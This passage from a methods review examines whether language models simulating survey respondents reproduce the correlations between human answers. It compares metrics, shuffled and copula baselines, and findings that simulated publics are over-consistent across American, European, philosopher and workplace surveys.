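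Bang and colleagues also divide the average size of the model's cross-domain correlations by the human average. A ratio above 1 means the simulated public's answers are more tightly linked than real people's. Because the average ignores signs, positive and negative correlations that arise by chance don't cancel out, so a program that drew every answer independently still had a ratio of 0.37 on one survey.

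### Measures of overall tightness

Other measures reduce each matrix to a single number before comparing the matrices. The first-component share and the determinant both come from the matrix's eigenvalues, which are the amounts of variation along its dimensions. If three questions all correlate at a positive *r*, the dimension on which the answers rise and fall together has an eigenvalue of 1 + 2*r*, and the other two dimensions each have an eigenvalue of 1 − *r*.

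first-component share = (1 + 2*r*) / 3

determinant = (1 − *r*)² × (1 + 2*r*)

| Measure | *r* = 0 | *r* = 0.2 | *r* = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-component share | 0.33 | 0.47 | 0.73 |
| Determinant | 1 | 0.90 | 0.35 |
| Dependence, −½ ln(determinant) | 0 | 0.05 | 0.52 |
| Cronbach's alpha | 0 | 0.43 | 0.82 |

The first-component share shows how close the answers come to lying on one line, such as left to right, but not what that line represents. A human sample and a simulated one could have the same share even if the humans divide by party while the simulated personas differ mainly in how readily they agree with any statement. The share also depends on the number of questions. If all the questions correlate at 0.2, it is 0.47 with three questions and 0.24 with 20.

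The determinant is the product of all the eigenvalues. It is 1 when no questions are correlated and 0 when a linear formula perfectly predicts the answers to one question from the answers to the others. Multiplying its natural logarithm by −½ gives a measure of dependence that is zero when there are no correlations and grows as they get stronger. Unlike the first-component share, this measure includes correlations along every dimension. But just two nearly identical questions can push the determinant close to 0. It is also exactly 0 whenever there are no more units than questions, so it would be useless for Williams and colleagues' matrix of 175 questions across ten groups.

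Cronbach's alpha is for questions that are meant to measure the same thing. For *k* questions,

alpha = *k* / (*k* − 1) × (1 − sum of the questions' variances / variance of the total score)

If answers move together, the variance of the total score exceeds the sum of the separate variances, and alpha rises. Researchers developing a questionnaire usually want a high alpha, but a simulation should match the human value. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė therefore score models on the gap between the model's alpha and the human one. Alpha doesn't measure links between scales, so a model could match it on every scale and still get every cross-domain correlation wrong.

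### Comparing whole sets of answers

Some patterns don't appear in any correlation between two questions. For example, a quarter of people might say yes to all three of a set of yes/no questions, while the rest divide evenly between those who say yes only to the first, only to the second, and only to the third. Every pair of questions then has a correlation of 0, yet any two answers determine the third.

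A distance between joint answer distributions can detect this because it compares how common each full combination of answers is. Huang and colleagues use the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far each distribution is from the average of the two. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and reaches its maximum, ln 2 (about 0.69), if no combination occurs in both.

With 20 yes/no questions and a thousand respondents, most combinations of answers never occur, so even two samples from the same public can look very different. Huang and colleagues therefore apply the measure to one short scale at a time. Bang and colleagues use energy distance, which counts similar combinations as closer than dissimilar ones. This equals twice the average distance between a human's answers and a simulated person's, minus both the average distance between two humans' answers and the average distance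 between two simulated people's answers.

A joint distance also rises when a model gets the answers to single questions wrong, so a large distance doesn't show whether the relationships between answers are wrong too. Training a classifier to separate real from simulated questionnaires has the same limitation. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė did this for 37 models, and the classifier separated every model's answers from human ones almost perfectly.

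### Setting baselines

An RMSE of 0.3 is hard to interpret without knowing what a simulation with no structure would score and how close a perfect one could get. To set a floor, researchers take the human data and shuffle the answers to each question among the respondents. This preserves each question's marginal distribution but removes the links between questions. To set a ceiling, they split the human sample randomly into two halves and compare them with each other.

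Williams and colleagues calculated both for their ten groups. The shuffled data had an RMSE of 0.849 and a correlation with the human entries of about 0, while the two halves had an RMSE of 0.006 and a correlation of 0.999. The shuffled RMSE is so high because correlations between group averages are large. Shuffled correlations across ten groups are typically about 0.33 in size, which implies a typical size of about 0.78 for the human ones (since 0.78² + 0.33² ≈ 0.849²). A matrix of zeros, which contains no information, would therefore have an RMSE of about 0.78, better than the shuffled data.

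The lowest error anyone could expect depends on the number of people sampled. Bang and colleagues call it the "human floor" and put it at 0.12 per pair, the error between their human samples. Chance alone would produce about that much error with 155 people in each sample. Libovický also uses the distances between the matrices of different countries, such as the United States and Iran, as a comparison.

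A Gaussian copula is a tougher baseline than shuffled answers, which are easy to beat. This statistical method estimates the distribution of answers to each question and the correlations between questions from human data, then generates simulated respondents whose answers follow both. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė compared it with language models on a score from 0 to 1 that combines five kinds of similarity to the answers of 263 employees.

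| Source of the answers | Score |
|---|---|
| Each question drawn separately from the human totals | 0.44 |
| Best of 37 language models | 0.81 |
| Copula using 163 other employees | 0.82 |
| Real answers of the 100 people simulated | 0.89 |

The copula had an advantage because it used complete questionnaires from real employees, while the models were given only descriptions of people. But anyone who already has such data has reason to ask what the language model adds. The last row also makes the result look slightly better than it should, because those 100 people are among the 263.

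### Checking reliability

Random answering weakens correlations, so it can make an over-consistent simulation match human data. Suppose human answers to each of two questions have a test-retest reliability of 0.75, and the settled opinions behind them correlate at 0.4. The observed correlation is 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.3. A simulated public whose settled opinions correlate at 0.8, twice the human figure, would produce the same observed correlation if its answers were random enough to lower their reliability to 0.375, since 0.8 × 0.375 = 0.3. The simulation would match the human correlation even though its simulated people hold opinions that are too tightly linked and change their answers too often.

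Asking each persona the same questions twice, in independent runs, exposes this. For each question, Bang and colleagues calculate

reliability = variance between personas' average answers / (that variance + average variance within a persona)

They then divide it by the human test-retest correlation. People can change their minds between tests, so this correlation is a lower bound on how reliable their answers are.

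In one test by Bang and colleagues, personas based on demographics and politics had a correlation error of 1.65, but only 52% of human reliability. When the researchers made the model favour its most probable answers, reliability rose to 94% of the human level and the error rose to 2.54. To prevent a method from getting a lower error just by adding noise, they vary how random the answers are, record both figures each time, and compare methods at the same reliability.

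The whole questionnaire has to be repeated in a fresh session. When the "American adult" answers everything in one session, the answers within each session correlate at 0.8, but the next session may produce a completely different person, so the reliability is 0. The usual correction for random error doesn't apply here, because the randomness in one answer carries over into the next.

High reliability alone is no evidence of a good simulation, because a stereotype can also be very stable. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė repeated the questionnaire 20 times for 31 models, and 23 of them were at least as reliable as a published human benchmark.

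### How much the set-up matters

In *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, Cummins (2025) tested how much a result can change when a researcher makes different but reasonable choices about the set-up. One study simulated 85 real people who had completed two scales, one on whether people generally get what they deserve and one on their gut feelings towards Black and white Americans. The 252 set-ups differed in the model used, how random its answers were or how much it reasoned, how much information the prompt included about each person, and whether the questions were asked all together, one scale at a time or one question at a time.

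The human correlation between the scales was 0.26. The simulated correlations ranged from −0.40 to 0.78. Small changes had large and irregular effects. With GPT-3.5, full demographic details and separate questions, raising the temperature, a setting that controls randomness, produced these results:

| Temperature | Simulated correlation |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.17 |
| 0.5 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 0.24 |
| 1.5 | −0.18 |

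Set-ups that ranked people more accurately by how strongly they believe that people get what they deserve tended to reproduce the correlation between the scales slightly less accurately.

Eighty-five people are too few to give a precise human benchmark. When Cummins split them into two halves, the correlations in one half typically differed from those in the other by 0.24, almost as much as a typical simulation differed from a human half. But the small sample can't explain the spread between set-ups, since all of them simulated the same 85 people. Randomness in the models' output can't explain much of it either, because the 31 usable set-ups with a temperature of 0 covered the full range from −0.40 to 0.78.

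Cummins then revisited part of *Out of One, Many* (2023), an influential study in which Argyle and colleagues had GPT-3 fill in missing answers from the 2016 American National Election Study. Cummins tested 66 set-ups on 500 of the respondents, and 53 of the set-ups gave usable results for all 11 questions. The correlation between the human and simulated associations ranged from 0.23 to 0.84, with a median of 0.58. For the original GPT-3 answers, it was 0.72. Depending on the set-up, a researcher could have reported an impressive match or a poor one for the same people and questions.

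Even the best of these scores has limitations. Cummins, like the original study, measured associations with Cramér's V, which works for unordered answers but has no sign, so a model could score well even if it reversed the direction of an association. Each simulated answer was also paired with the same person's real answers to the other questions, so this tests prediction more than the ability to invent a whole respondent. The models tested are now old, although the newer ones did no better than the older ones.

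Cummins recommends deciding in advance which human pattern the simulation should match, reporting results for all plausible set-ups, and using one part of the human data to choose a set-up and the rest to test it. With the 85 people, the set-up that came closest in one half matched the human correlation of 0.17, but in the other half it produced −0.02, where the human correlation was 0.36. With the 500 election-study respondents, the best set-up from one half did nearly as well in the other, scoring 0.88 in the first and 0.80 in the second.

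## Can a model match each question and miss the relations between them?

Yes, researchers have found small models from a few years ago and models released in 2026 that come close to people's answers on single questions but get the relations between those answers wrong. The first well-known study of simulated respondents had suggested that models capture these relations.

### Why simulated surveys looked promising

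In *Out of One, Many*, Argyle and colleagues set four criteria for using a language model in place of survey respondents. Readers shouldn't be able to tell its answers from human ones, the answers should fit the persona's description, and they should follow naturally from the question. The fourth, pattern correspondence, requires the links between ideas, demographics and behaviour in the simulated answers to match those in comparable human data.

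"Out of One, Many" tested GPT-3, a 2020 model, on the American National Election Studies, a long-running survey of voters. GPT-3 received a short first-person description of a real respondent and completed a sentence about how that person had voted. For the 2012, 2016 and 2020 elections, its answers correlated at 0.90 to 0.94 with the votes people reported, although it did poorly for people who leaned towards neither party. The descriptions included party and ideology, so a model could score well just by predicting that people vote for their own party's candidate.

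Another test came closer to pattern correspondence. GPT-3 was given eleven of a respondent's real answers from 2016 and predicted the twelfth, and this was repeated until each of the twelve had been predicted. On a scale from 0 to 1, the associations involving predicted answers differed from the human ones by an average of 0.026. This average keeps the sign of each difference, so errors in opposite directions cancel out. GPT-3 was also filling gaps in real people's answers rather than inventing whole respondents.

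Argyle and colleagues recommended using simulated samples to develop hypotheses and try out studies before paying for human respondents. That use depends on the model reproducing the relations between people's answers, since most hypotheses in social science are about how variables are related.

### Good averages, altered relations

In a larger test in 2023, political scientists had GPT-3.5 Turbo, then the model behind ChatGPT, answer as 7,530 real respondents from the 2016 and 2020 election surveys. For each respondent, the model rated from 0 to 100 how warmly that person would feel towards groups such as Muslims, liberals and the two main parties. Its average rating for every group was within one standard deviation of the human average, and its averages put the groups in roughly the same order as the human ones.

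The simulated ratings varied much less than people's, however, so using them to plan a study could lead a researcher to recruit too few people. The simulated data implied that 33 people would be enough to detect a rise in hostility between the parties since 2012, while the same calculation with human data gives roughly 300.

The political scientists also estimated how each trait in the persona's description, such as age, race, income or party, related to its ratings with the other traits held constant. These relationships differed significantly from the human ones in 48% of cases. Of those, 32% had the opposite sign, or about 15% of all the relationships. The relationships for ideology matched the human ones most closely.

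These are relationships between a persona's description and its answers, not between one answer and another. But much of the correlation between answers comes from the description. For example, if a model exaggerates how much age affects feelings towards both Muslims and Christians, it also distorts the correlation between those feelings.

### Accuracy and structure in the same test

Libovický measured both on the same answers. He put 143 questions from the World Values Survey to four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters (Llama 3, Mistral, EuroLLM and Qwen 2.5). He made the questions less personal, for example by replacing "your life" with "human life", and asked them in English, German and Czech. Each model answered the whole questionnaire in one conversation and repeated it in many separate conversations. In some runs it gave only a number, and in others it gave its reasons first.

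The error on single questions is the average squared difference between the model's answers and the human averages, with all answers on a 0-to-1 scale. The structural distance compares the correlations across a model's runs with the correlations across people. The table shows results for English prompts, with Americans as the comparison group.

| Model | Form of answer | Error on single questions | Strength of correlations | Structural distance |
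|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | Reasons first | 0.022 | 2.80 | 1.62 |
| Mistral | Number only | 0.041 | 1.77 | 1.17 |
| Llama 3 | Reasons first | 0.059 | 1.70 | 1.29 |
| EuroLLM | Number only | 0.059 | 2.55 | 1.56 |
| Qwen 2.5 | Reasons first | 0.062 | 1.52 | 1.25 |
| Llama 3 | Number only | 0.073 | 0.90 | 1.26 |
| Qwen 2.5 | Number only | 0.074 | 3.33 | 2.13 |
| EuroLLM | Reasons first | 0.125 | 2.97 | 1.74 |
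| People in six countries | – | 0.009–0.069 | 1.06–1.66 | 0.64–0.95 |

The last row gives the errors and distances between pairs of countries. Mistral's error of 0.022 is about as large as the difference between two Western countries, but its structural distance of 1.62 is far greater than the distance between any two of the six human populations, including Americans and Iranians (0.95). Having Mistral give its reasons first halved its error on single questions but moved its structure further from the human one.

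The strength column shows that a model's correlations can be too strong overall or can fall between the wrong questions. Strength is the distance from a matrix with no correlations. It is 1.66 for Americans and 2.80 for Mistral, so Mistral would be at least 1.14 away from Americans even if it linked exactly the right questions. Simulations of Americans often show this excess constraint. When Llama 3 gave its reasons first, its strength was almost the same as Americans', but it was still 1.29 away because its correlations were in the wrong places.

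Libovický also reports a correlation of −0.39 between the two kinds of error, meaning that set-ups with better answers to single questions tended to have worse structure. That figure appears to cover only Llama 3 and Mistral. Within single models, the correlation was −0.37 for Llama 3 and −0.66 for Mistral, but 0.28 for EuroLLM and 0.12 for Qwen 2.5. Across the eight set-ups in the table, it is 0.33. These results do not establish a general trade-off. It is safer to conclude that low error on single questions is a poor guide to structure, and none of the eight set-ups came within the human range on structure.

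### Fine-tuning against persona prompts

Williams and colleagues compared two ways of making Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model, answer as ten groups: men, women, people over 30, old people, Germans, Americans, Latin Americans, Middle Easterners, liberals and conservatives. One method was a persona prompt. The other, OpinionGPT, adds a separate component to the model for each group, trained on text from Reddit forums where members of that group answer questions, such as AskAGerman.

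Fine-tuning matched human answers to single questions better than persona prompts did. On a scale from 0 (a perfect match with the human distribution) to 1 (the worst possible), fine-tuning scored 0.198 on average and the persona prompts scored 0.219. Fine-tuning was closer to the human answers for eight of the ten groups. The persona prompts also produced too little variety. Williams and colleagues report that for 17 of the 193 questions, the liberal persona gave the same answer every time they asked.

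The ranking of the methods mostly reversed on structure. The table compares each method's correlation matrix with the human one, first for individual questions and then after averaging the questions into 12 topics, such as religion and migration.

| | Fine-tuning | Persona prompts | Shuffled human data | Two halves of the human data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions: correlation with the human matrix | 0.090 | 0.158 | −0.004 | 0.999 |
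| Questions: root-mean-square error | 0.638 | 0.679 | 0.849 | 0.006 |
| Topics: correlation with the human matrix | −0.018 | 0.240 | 0.001 | 0.997 |
| Topics: root-mean-square error | 0.718 | 0.676 | 0.914 | 0.011 |

Persona prompts were better at identifying which questions go together, but their correlation of 0.158 with the human matrix accounts for only 2.5% of its variation. Fine-tuning had smaller errors on individual questions, so which method is better depends partly on the measure. Both were very far from the human data on every measure.

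Williams and colleagues suggest that training a separate component for each group may have let the groups diverge, while the personas all used the same underlying model. They didn't test this explanation.

### How much do these two studies show?

All five models were small and are now old. Phi-3 Mini's answers also depended heavily on the order of the answer options. When Williams and colleagues reversed the order, its average answer moved by about 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1, much more than people's answers usually move after such a change. They reversed the options in half of all runs to balance this out, but a model this sensitive to option order is a poor guide to what better models can do.

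Neither study measured constraint in Converse's sense. Four of the ten groups that Williams and colleagues compared are places, so the human matrix probably reflects how the Middle East differs from Germany more than how one German differs from another. Their confidence intervals are narrow (0.15 to 0.17 for the persona prompts), but they account only for randomness in the model's answers. A different set of ten groups could give a very different result.

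Libovický's runs had no personas, so some of the correlation between answers may come from a model's earlier answers influencing its later ones. A model that chooses low numbers early in a conversation, for example, may keep choosing them. The same model might do better or worse with a persona.

The evidence is also skewed towards English and the West. Williams and colleagues used only English prompts, even for Middle Easterners. Libovický compared his models with Iranians and Chinese people but did not prompt the models in Persian or Chinese. The World Values Survey grew out of a European project.

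Given these limits, we can't safely conclude that language models in general fail to reproduce human structure. The limits weaken the narrower claim, that matching single questions doesn't guarantee matching the structure, much less, because it needs only one clear counterexample and Mistral is one. The two designs also had nearly opposite weaknesses, since one used personas without memory between questions and the other used memory without personas.

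### The same gap in newer models

Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Probable but Not Valid*, found a similar split with much newer systems. They gave the profiles of 100 Lithuanian employees to 47 ordinary language models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, and to 14 "decision models". Decision models return a probability for each answer option instead of writing text. Averaged over the employees, these probabilities came much closer to the human distributions than single rounded answers did. But 33 of the 47 ordinary models reproduced the pattern of correlations better than any decision model.

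A likely reason is that a decision model produces a separate distribution for every question, while an ordinary model writes all 68 answers in one text and can make later answers fit earlier ones. The two kinds of model also received the profiles in different languages and formats, so the comparison can't isolate the cause. In ten product lines, no latest release clearly beat its predecessors on the overall score, which combines structure with other measures, and five were clearly worse than an earlier release.

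When simulated data gets the relations between attitudes wrong, researchers can find effects that don't exist. In their earlier audit of 37 models, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė looked at chains in which one attitude affects another through a third. Seven of these chains showed no significant effect in the human data, but four of those seven showed one in the simulated data.

Those questions were about work, but Kumagae and Kaneko (2026) tested values and politics in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*. They had six models play Americans answering 100 questions from the World Values Survey and 100 from the American election survey. For each real respondent, they found the simulated person whose full set of answers was closest. They compared the distance to that match with the distance between real respondents and their nearest real neighbours, concentrating on the people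 who were hardest to match. A score of 1 means the simulated public covers real people as well as another human sample would, and higher scores are worse.

| Source of the answers | World Values Survey | Election survey |
|---|---|---|
| Copula fitted to the human data | 1.04 | 1.09 |
| Six models, after correcting the distribution for each question | 1.13–1.15 | 1.18–1.23 |
| Each question drawn separately from the human distribution | 1.16 | 1.25 |
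| Six models, uncorrected | 1.20–1.28 | 1.28–1.37 |

Without correction, all six models did worse than a program that drew each answer independently from the human distribution for that question. When Kumagae and Kaneko used those distributions to correct the models' answers, the models did slightly better than independent draws. So they had learned something about which answers go together, but less than the copula gets from the correlations between pairs of questions. Two stronger models, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, came closer to real respondents, but no model beat the copula in any setting tested.

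## Are simulated people more consistent than real ones?

Simulated people are usually more consistent than real ones. Their opinions on unrelated subjects tend to fit together better, and far more of their answers can be predicted from a short description of them. This holds for simulations of political attitudes in the United States and Europe, of professional philosophers, and of employees answering questions about work. Most exceptions involve unusually random answers or links between the wrong questions.

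### American attitudes

Barrie and Cerina (2026), in *Synthetic personas distort the structure of human belief systems*, found that simulated people's attitudes were substantially more constrained, meaning more strongly correlated across questions, than those of real people. They gave 28 language models personas based on demographic traits and compared their answers to 52 attitude questions with answers from the 2024 General Social Survey, which interviews a national sample of American adults. They measured constraint from polychoric correlations, using the share of variance explained by the first component and a measure of dependence based on the determinant.

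Barrie and Cerina then controlled for the traits in the persona, and constraint fell far more for the models than for people. As in the earlier example of progressive and conservative personas, answers can correlate across a whole simulated public but hardly at all among personas with the same description. Real people with the same traits still differ in outlook, so more of the correlation between their answers remains.

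They also measured how the simulated answers varied along the dimensions that best describe human answers. Too much of the variation lay along the main dimension, and some of the lesser ones were missing. If the main dimension ran from liberal to conservative, for example, people who favour both free markets and abortion rights would stand out only on a lesser dimension. A simulated public without that dimension would contain too few of them.

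Bang and colleagues measured the excess using three American surveys. One asked 622 paid online participants about climate, financial regulation, infrastructure, veterans' care and taxes. Another used 12 questions from the 2024 General Social Survey, on subjects from redistribution to abortion, answered by 856 people. The third asked 1,284 people about federal spending in five areas. Each persona stated a real respondent's age, gender, race, education, party and ideology. The table shows the simulated figure divided by the human one, so 1 is a perfect match.

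| Model and survey | Cross-domain correlations | Gap between the parties | Spread within each party | Share of variation explained by party |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B, policy | 1.73 | 1.84 | 0.91 | 3.18 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, General Social Survey | 2.36 | 1.39 | 0.83 | 2.46 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, spending | 1.58 | 1.55 | 0.87 | 2.74 |
| Gemma-4-26B, policy | 2.80 | 1.76 | 0.56 | 4.30 |
| Gemma-4-26B, General Social Survey | 3.23 | 1.56 | 0.63 | 3.21 |
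| Gemma-4-26B, spending | 2.04 | 1.76 | 0.62 | 3.70 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, policy | 4.65 | 2.23 | 0.41 | 7.56 |
| Two human samples | 0.98–1.08 | 0.98–1.09 | 1.00–1.04 | 1.01–1.20 |

All the figures for the models are off in the same direction, and each error is larger than the difference between two human samples. Correlations between questions on the same subject were also too strong, but only by a factor of 1.2 to 2.4. The correlations are therefore most inflated where people's own opinions are only loosely connected.

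The figures for party are especially large. If party explained 7.56 times as much of the variation in GPT-6.1 Sol's answers to the policy survey as in people's, it explained at most about 13% of the variation in people's answers, because a share can't exceed 100%. If the human share was 10%, GPT-6.1 Sol's was 76%. Bang and colleagues compare the simulated public to a population of ideologues, a group that made up only 2.5% of Converse's sample.

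GPT-6.1 Sol, the most capable of the three models, is the furthest from people on every measure. Because it also answered everything in one call, this isn't clean evidence that more capable models are more rigid, but it does show that using a frontier model doesn't guarantee a more realistic simulated public.

Correcting the answers to individual questions doesn't remove the excess correlation. After Bang and colleagues matched the distribution of answers to each question to the human one, cross-domain correlations on the policy survey were still 1.54 times the human level for Qwen and 2.43 times for Gemma. Matching the distributions separately within each party lowered Qwen's figure to 1.21, but random answering masked much of the excess. The figure was 1.66 once the personas were about as reliable as people.

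### European attitudes and more detailed personas

Six facts about a person leave a model with a lot to guess. *Answering the persona, not the person* (Suchecki and Florès, 2026) used 31 facts about each of 14,000 respondents to the European Social Survey, 500 from each of 28 countries. The facts were the person's country, nine personal details such as education, and their answers to 21 questions based on Schwartz's theory of personal values. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini took on these personas and answered 15 questions on subjects including immigration, religion, climate change and trust.

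Suchecki and Florès counted the effective dimensions of the answers with the participation ratio:

participation ratio = (sum of the eigenvalues)² / sum of the squared eigenvalues

For 15 questions, this is 15 if none of the answers correlate and 1 if they all move in lockstep. It was 9.67 for people, 5.03 for Gemini and 5.31 for GPT-5-mini. If all questions are first put on a common scale, the ratio for *k* questions can also be written as

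participation ratio = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × average squared correlation)

On that basis, the typical correlation between two questions was about 0.20 for real people, 0.38 for Gemini and 0.36 for GPT-5-mini. These figures pool all 28 countries, so they reflect differences between countries as well as between people in the same country.

The models' answers also depended too much on the persona's description. The 31 facts in it explained 19% of the variation in people's answers, but 70% of the variation in Gemini's and 73% in GPT-5-mini's. Random error in people's answers can't account for a gap this wide, because even if half the variation were error, the facts would explain only 38% of the rest.

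Simulated people were more typical than real ones. Suchecki and Florès estimated the average answer for people with each set of traits. Gemini's answers correlated with these averages at 0.59 and GPT-5-mini's at 0.55, while real people's answers correlated at only 0.44. Gemini's answers correlated at just 0.28 with those of the particular people it was imitating, and GPT-5-mini's at 0.26. Such answers can be sensible guesses about individuals, but they leave out most of the differences between real people.

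Running the same persona repeatedly didn't restore those differences. The variation between runs was only 12% of the variation among people that the 31 facts left unexplained.

### Philosophers

Converse's congressional candidates had more tightly connected opinions than the public, so people who think about a subject professionally might be easier to simulate. Shi and Haupt (2026), in *The Collapse of Heterogeneity in Silicon Philosophers*, tested this with 277 professional philosophers who had listed their views on a professional website. Each persona gave a philosopher's university, doctorate, specialisms and interests, but none of their opinions. Seven models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and several small open models, answered 100 questions, one at a time, on subjects from the existence of God to capital punishment.

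The real philosophers disagreed more. On a typical question, their answers had 1.4 to 2.4 times the variance of the models' answers.

Shi and Haupt also correlated about 40 background facts with the answers. GPT-5.1 had the strongest correlation of any model, 0.93, between specialising in the philosophy of biology and holding that personal identity is biological. Among the 277 philosophers, the strongest correlation was 0.57, and in a 2020 survey of 1,785 philosophers it was 0.29.

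The largest of some 9,000 correlations is an extreme case, and the average shows a different pattern. It was 0.099 for the 277 philosophers and slightly lower, between 0.077 and 0.091, for the models. But the philosophers skipped 81% of the questions, leaving about 53 answers to each. With so few answers, chance alone produces an average correlation of around 0.1, so this comparison can't show that the models' answers were as weakly related to each other as the philosophers' were.

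Much of the excess came from simulated specialists agreeing with each other:

- **Ancient philosophy.** In the 2020 survey, specialists were 26 percentage points more likely than other philosophers to hold an Aristotelian view of practical reason. In the models, the average difference was 69 points.
- **Philosophy of biology.** The 2020 survey found no significant link with the biological view of personal identity. Four of the seven models produced one, with an average difference of 43 points.
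- **Philosophy of religion.** Here the stereotype is accurate. In the 2020 survey, 78% of specialists accepted theism, 61 points more than other philosophers, and GPT-5.1 also produced a strong link.

The 277 philosophers included fewer than five specialists in some of these fields, so the larger survey is the better guide.

Opinions were also connected differently in the models' answers than in the philosophers'. Six dimensions captured 22% of the variation in the philosophers' answers and 28–34% in the models'. The philosophers' leading dimension combined questions from logic, metaphysics and the philosophy of mind. GPT-4o's was mostly about the mind and consciousness, perhaps because it grouped questions that sound alike. The correlation between the models' matrices and the human one was only 0.04 to 0.16. But the missing answers make the human matrix noisy, so even a perfect simulation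 would have scored well below 1.

Fine-tuning helped with some of this. Shi and Haupt trained the small model Llama 3.1 8B on 3,434 examples to prefer a philosopher's real position to its opposite. This brought the spread of weak and strong correlations between its answers much closer to the philosophers', cutting the divergence by 60%. But the model was hardly better at identifying which opinions go together, as the correlation between its matrix and the human one rose only from 0.064 to 0.083. Its answers also became more uniform, with their variance falling by a third. On 15 questions, every simulated philosopher gave the same answer.

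### Questionnaires about work

Party affiliation can't explain excess consistency in a questionnaire that has nothing to do with politics. In two audits, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė asked about employees' performance, engagement with their work and attitudes to change in their organisation. The personas listed 11 facts, such as age, education and whether the person was a manager. The table shows results from the second audit. Its last column gives the correlation between the entries of each matrix and those of the matrix for all 263 employees.

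| Source of the answers | Average correlation between questions | First-component share | Match with the human pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| 263 employees | 0.22 | 0.28 | – |
| The 100 employees simulated | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.92 |
| Median of 47 ordinary models | 0.36 | 0.49 | 0.73 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.60 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.24 | 0.32 | 0.57 |
| 14 decision models | 0.13–0.44 | 0.24–0.49 | 0.15–0.66 |

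Of the 47 ordinary models, 42 had a higher average correlation than the 100 employees they simulated. In the median model, a single dimension captured about half of the variation.

In the first audit, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė tested whether simulated employees' answers distinguished between related traits. The questionnaire has 12 subscales, including separate ones for vigour, dedication and absorption in one's work. For each pair of subscales within an instrument, they compared how strongly items correlated across the two subscales with how strongly they correlated within each. By a standard threshold, 33% of the pairs were too closely related to count as distinct among real employees, compared with an average of 67% across the 37 models. For example, a simulated employee who scores high on dedication tends to score high on vigour too, more so than a real employee does.

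Simulated employees also used less of the answer scale. The standard deviation of one person's answers across the questionnaire was 1.19 for real employees and 0.79 for simulated ones.

### Why a simple statistical model did so well

The Gaussian copula in the first audit contains no information about work, Lithuania or the meaning of the questions. It generates imaginary employees in four steps:

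1. Rank the real employees' answers to each question and replace the ranks with values from a bell curve.
2. Calculate the correlation between these values for every pair of questions.
3. Draw imaginary people at random whose values have the same correlations.
4. Turn each value back into an answer, making each option as common as it was among the real employees.

A copula fitted to all 263 employees scored 0.94 out of 1, far above the best language model's 0.81, because the method copies both the individual answers and the correlations between them. But the score measured similarity to those same 263 people. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė's fairer comparison, given earlier, used a copula fitted only to the 163 employees whom the models weren't simulating. It scored 0.82, level with the best model, MiniMax M3, and higher than the other 36.

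| Part of the score | Weight | Copula from the other 163 employees | MiniMax M3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers to single questions | 25% | 0.98 | 0.71 |
| Pattern of correlations | 25% | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Cronbach's alpha | 20% | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Effect of attitudes on performance through engagement | 20% | 0.72 | 1.00 |
| Differences between demographic groups | 10% | 0.38 | 0.52 |

The copula's score came mainly from single questions, and MiniMax M3 closed most of the gap by almost exactly matching one relationship between attitudes, engagement and performance. The two did about equally well on the pattern of correlations, but this part of the score ignores the correlations' overall strength, which averaged 0.37 for MiniMax M3 and 0.22 for people. A score that penalised overly strong correlations would have favoured the copula more.

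The copula also improves more than the best language model as the number of simulated people grows. On the first three parts of the score, both got 0.69 with 10 people, but with 200 the copula reached 0.82 and the language model 0.74. Much of the copula's error is chance, which averages out as more people are simulated, while a model's systematic errors remain.

The profiles gave the language models little information about how people would answer. In the second audit, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė used the same 11 facts in a regression to predict each person's answers. The regression did only 1% better than predicting the distribution of other employees' answers for everyone. The links between real answers therefore come mostly from differences between people that the profile doesn't mention. The copula gets the effects of these differences from the human correlations, but a language model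 has to generate them without that data.

The second audit also makes the copula's result look less secure. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė rescored everything using only the 100 simulated employees as the reference, which removed the copula's advantage of being partly scored against the people it came from. Its average fell to 0.75, while MiniMax M2.7, the best model on this test, scored 0.84. Samples of 100 other real employees averaged 0.79. Since a language model scored higher than real people, the samples are too small to determine from these scores which of the best sources is most human.

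### Where simulated answers are looser

Several models in the work audits had a realistic amount of structure. Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 397B confused subscales no more often than people did. GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-6 Luna had almost the same average correlation and first-component share as the employees. But both matched the human pattern less well than the median model, so some of their links were too strong and others too weak. In GPT-5.4-mini's answers, for example, attitudes to change and performance at work had a correlation of 0.75, twice the 0.37 in the human answers.

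The decision models were also closer to people, with a median average correlation of 0.28. But they separated the subscales poorly. Among the employees, the average correlation within a subscale was 0.16 higher than the average between subscales. This difference was smaller for 13 of the 14 decision models, and only 0.02 for two. A single dimension captured 52–85% of the variation in the decision models' average answers before Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė rounded them to whole options. These models mostly placed each employee on one general scale from negative to positive, and rounding then weakened the correlations.

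Some ways of simulating people produce correlations that are clearly too weak. Asking each question separately can have this effect when the persona contains little information about the person, as Huang and colleagues' results on teachers suggest. In Bang and colleagues' tests, personas with invented life stories from a method called Anthology had cross-domain correlations only 0.66 to 0.69 times the human level. These personas were also only about 60% as reliable as people, so noise accounted for part of the weakness. Qwen at a high temperature came closer, at 0.86 times the human level, but was only a third as reliable as people.

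A model's answers can follow the persona's description too closely overall but not closely enough on particular questions. Suchecki and Florès found this for interest in politics. The details in the description explained 21% of the variation in people's answers. The same details explained variation equal to 10% of the human total in Gemini's answers and 5% in GPT-5-mini's. The models' answers varied little, because 80% of Gemini's personas and 89% of GPT-5-mini's said they were "quite interested", compared with a third of people. About 20% of people said they were not at all interested, compared with only 0.1% of the models' answers.

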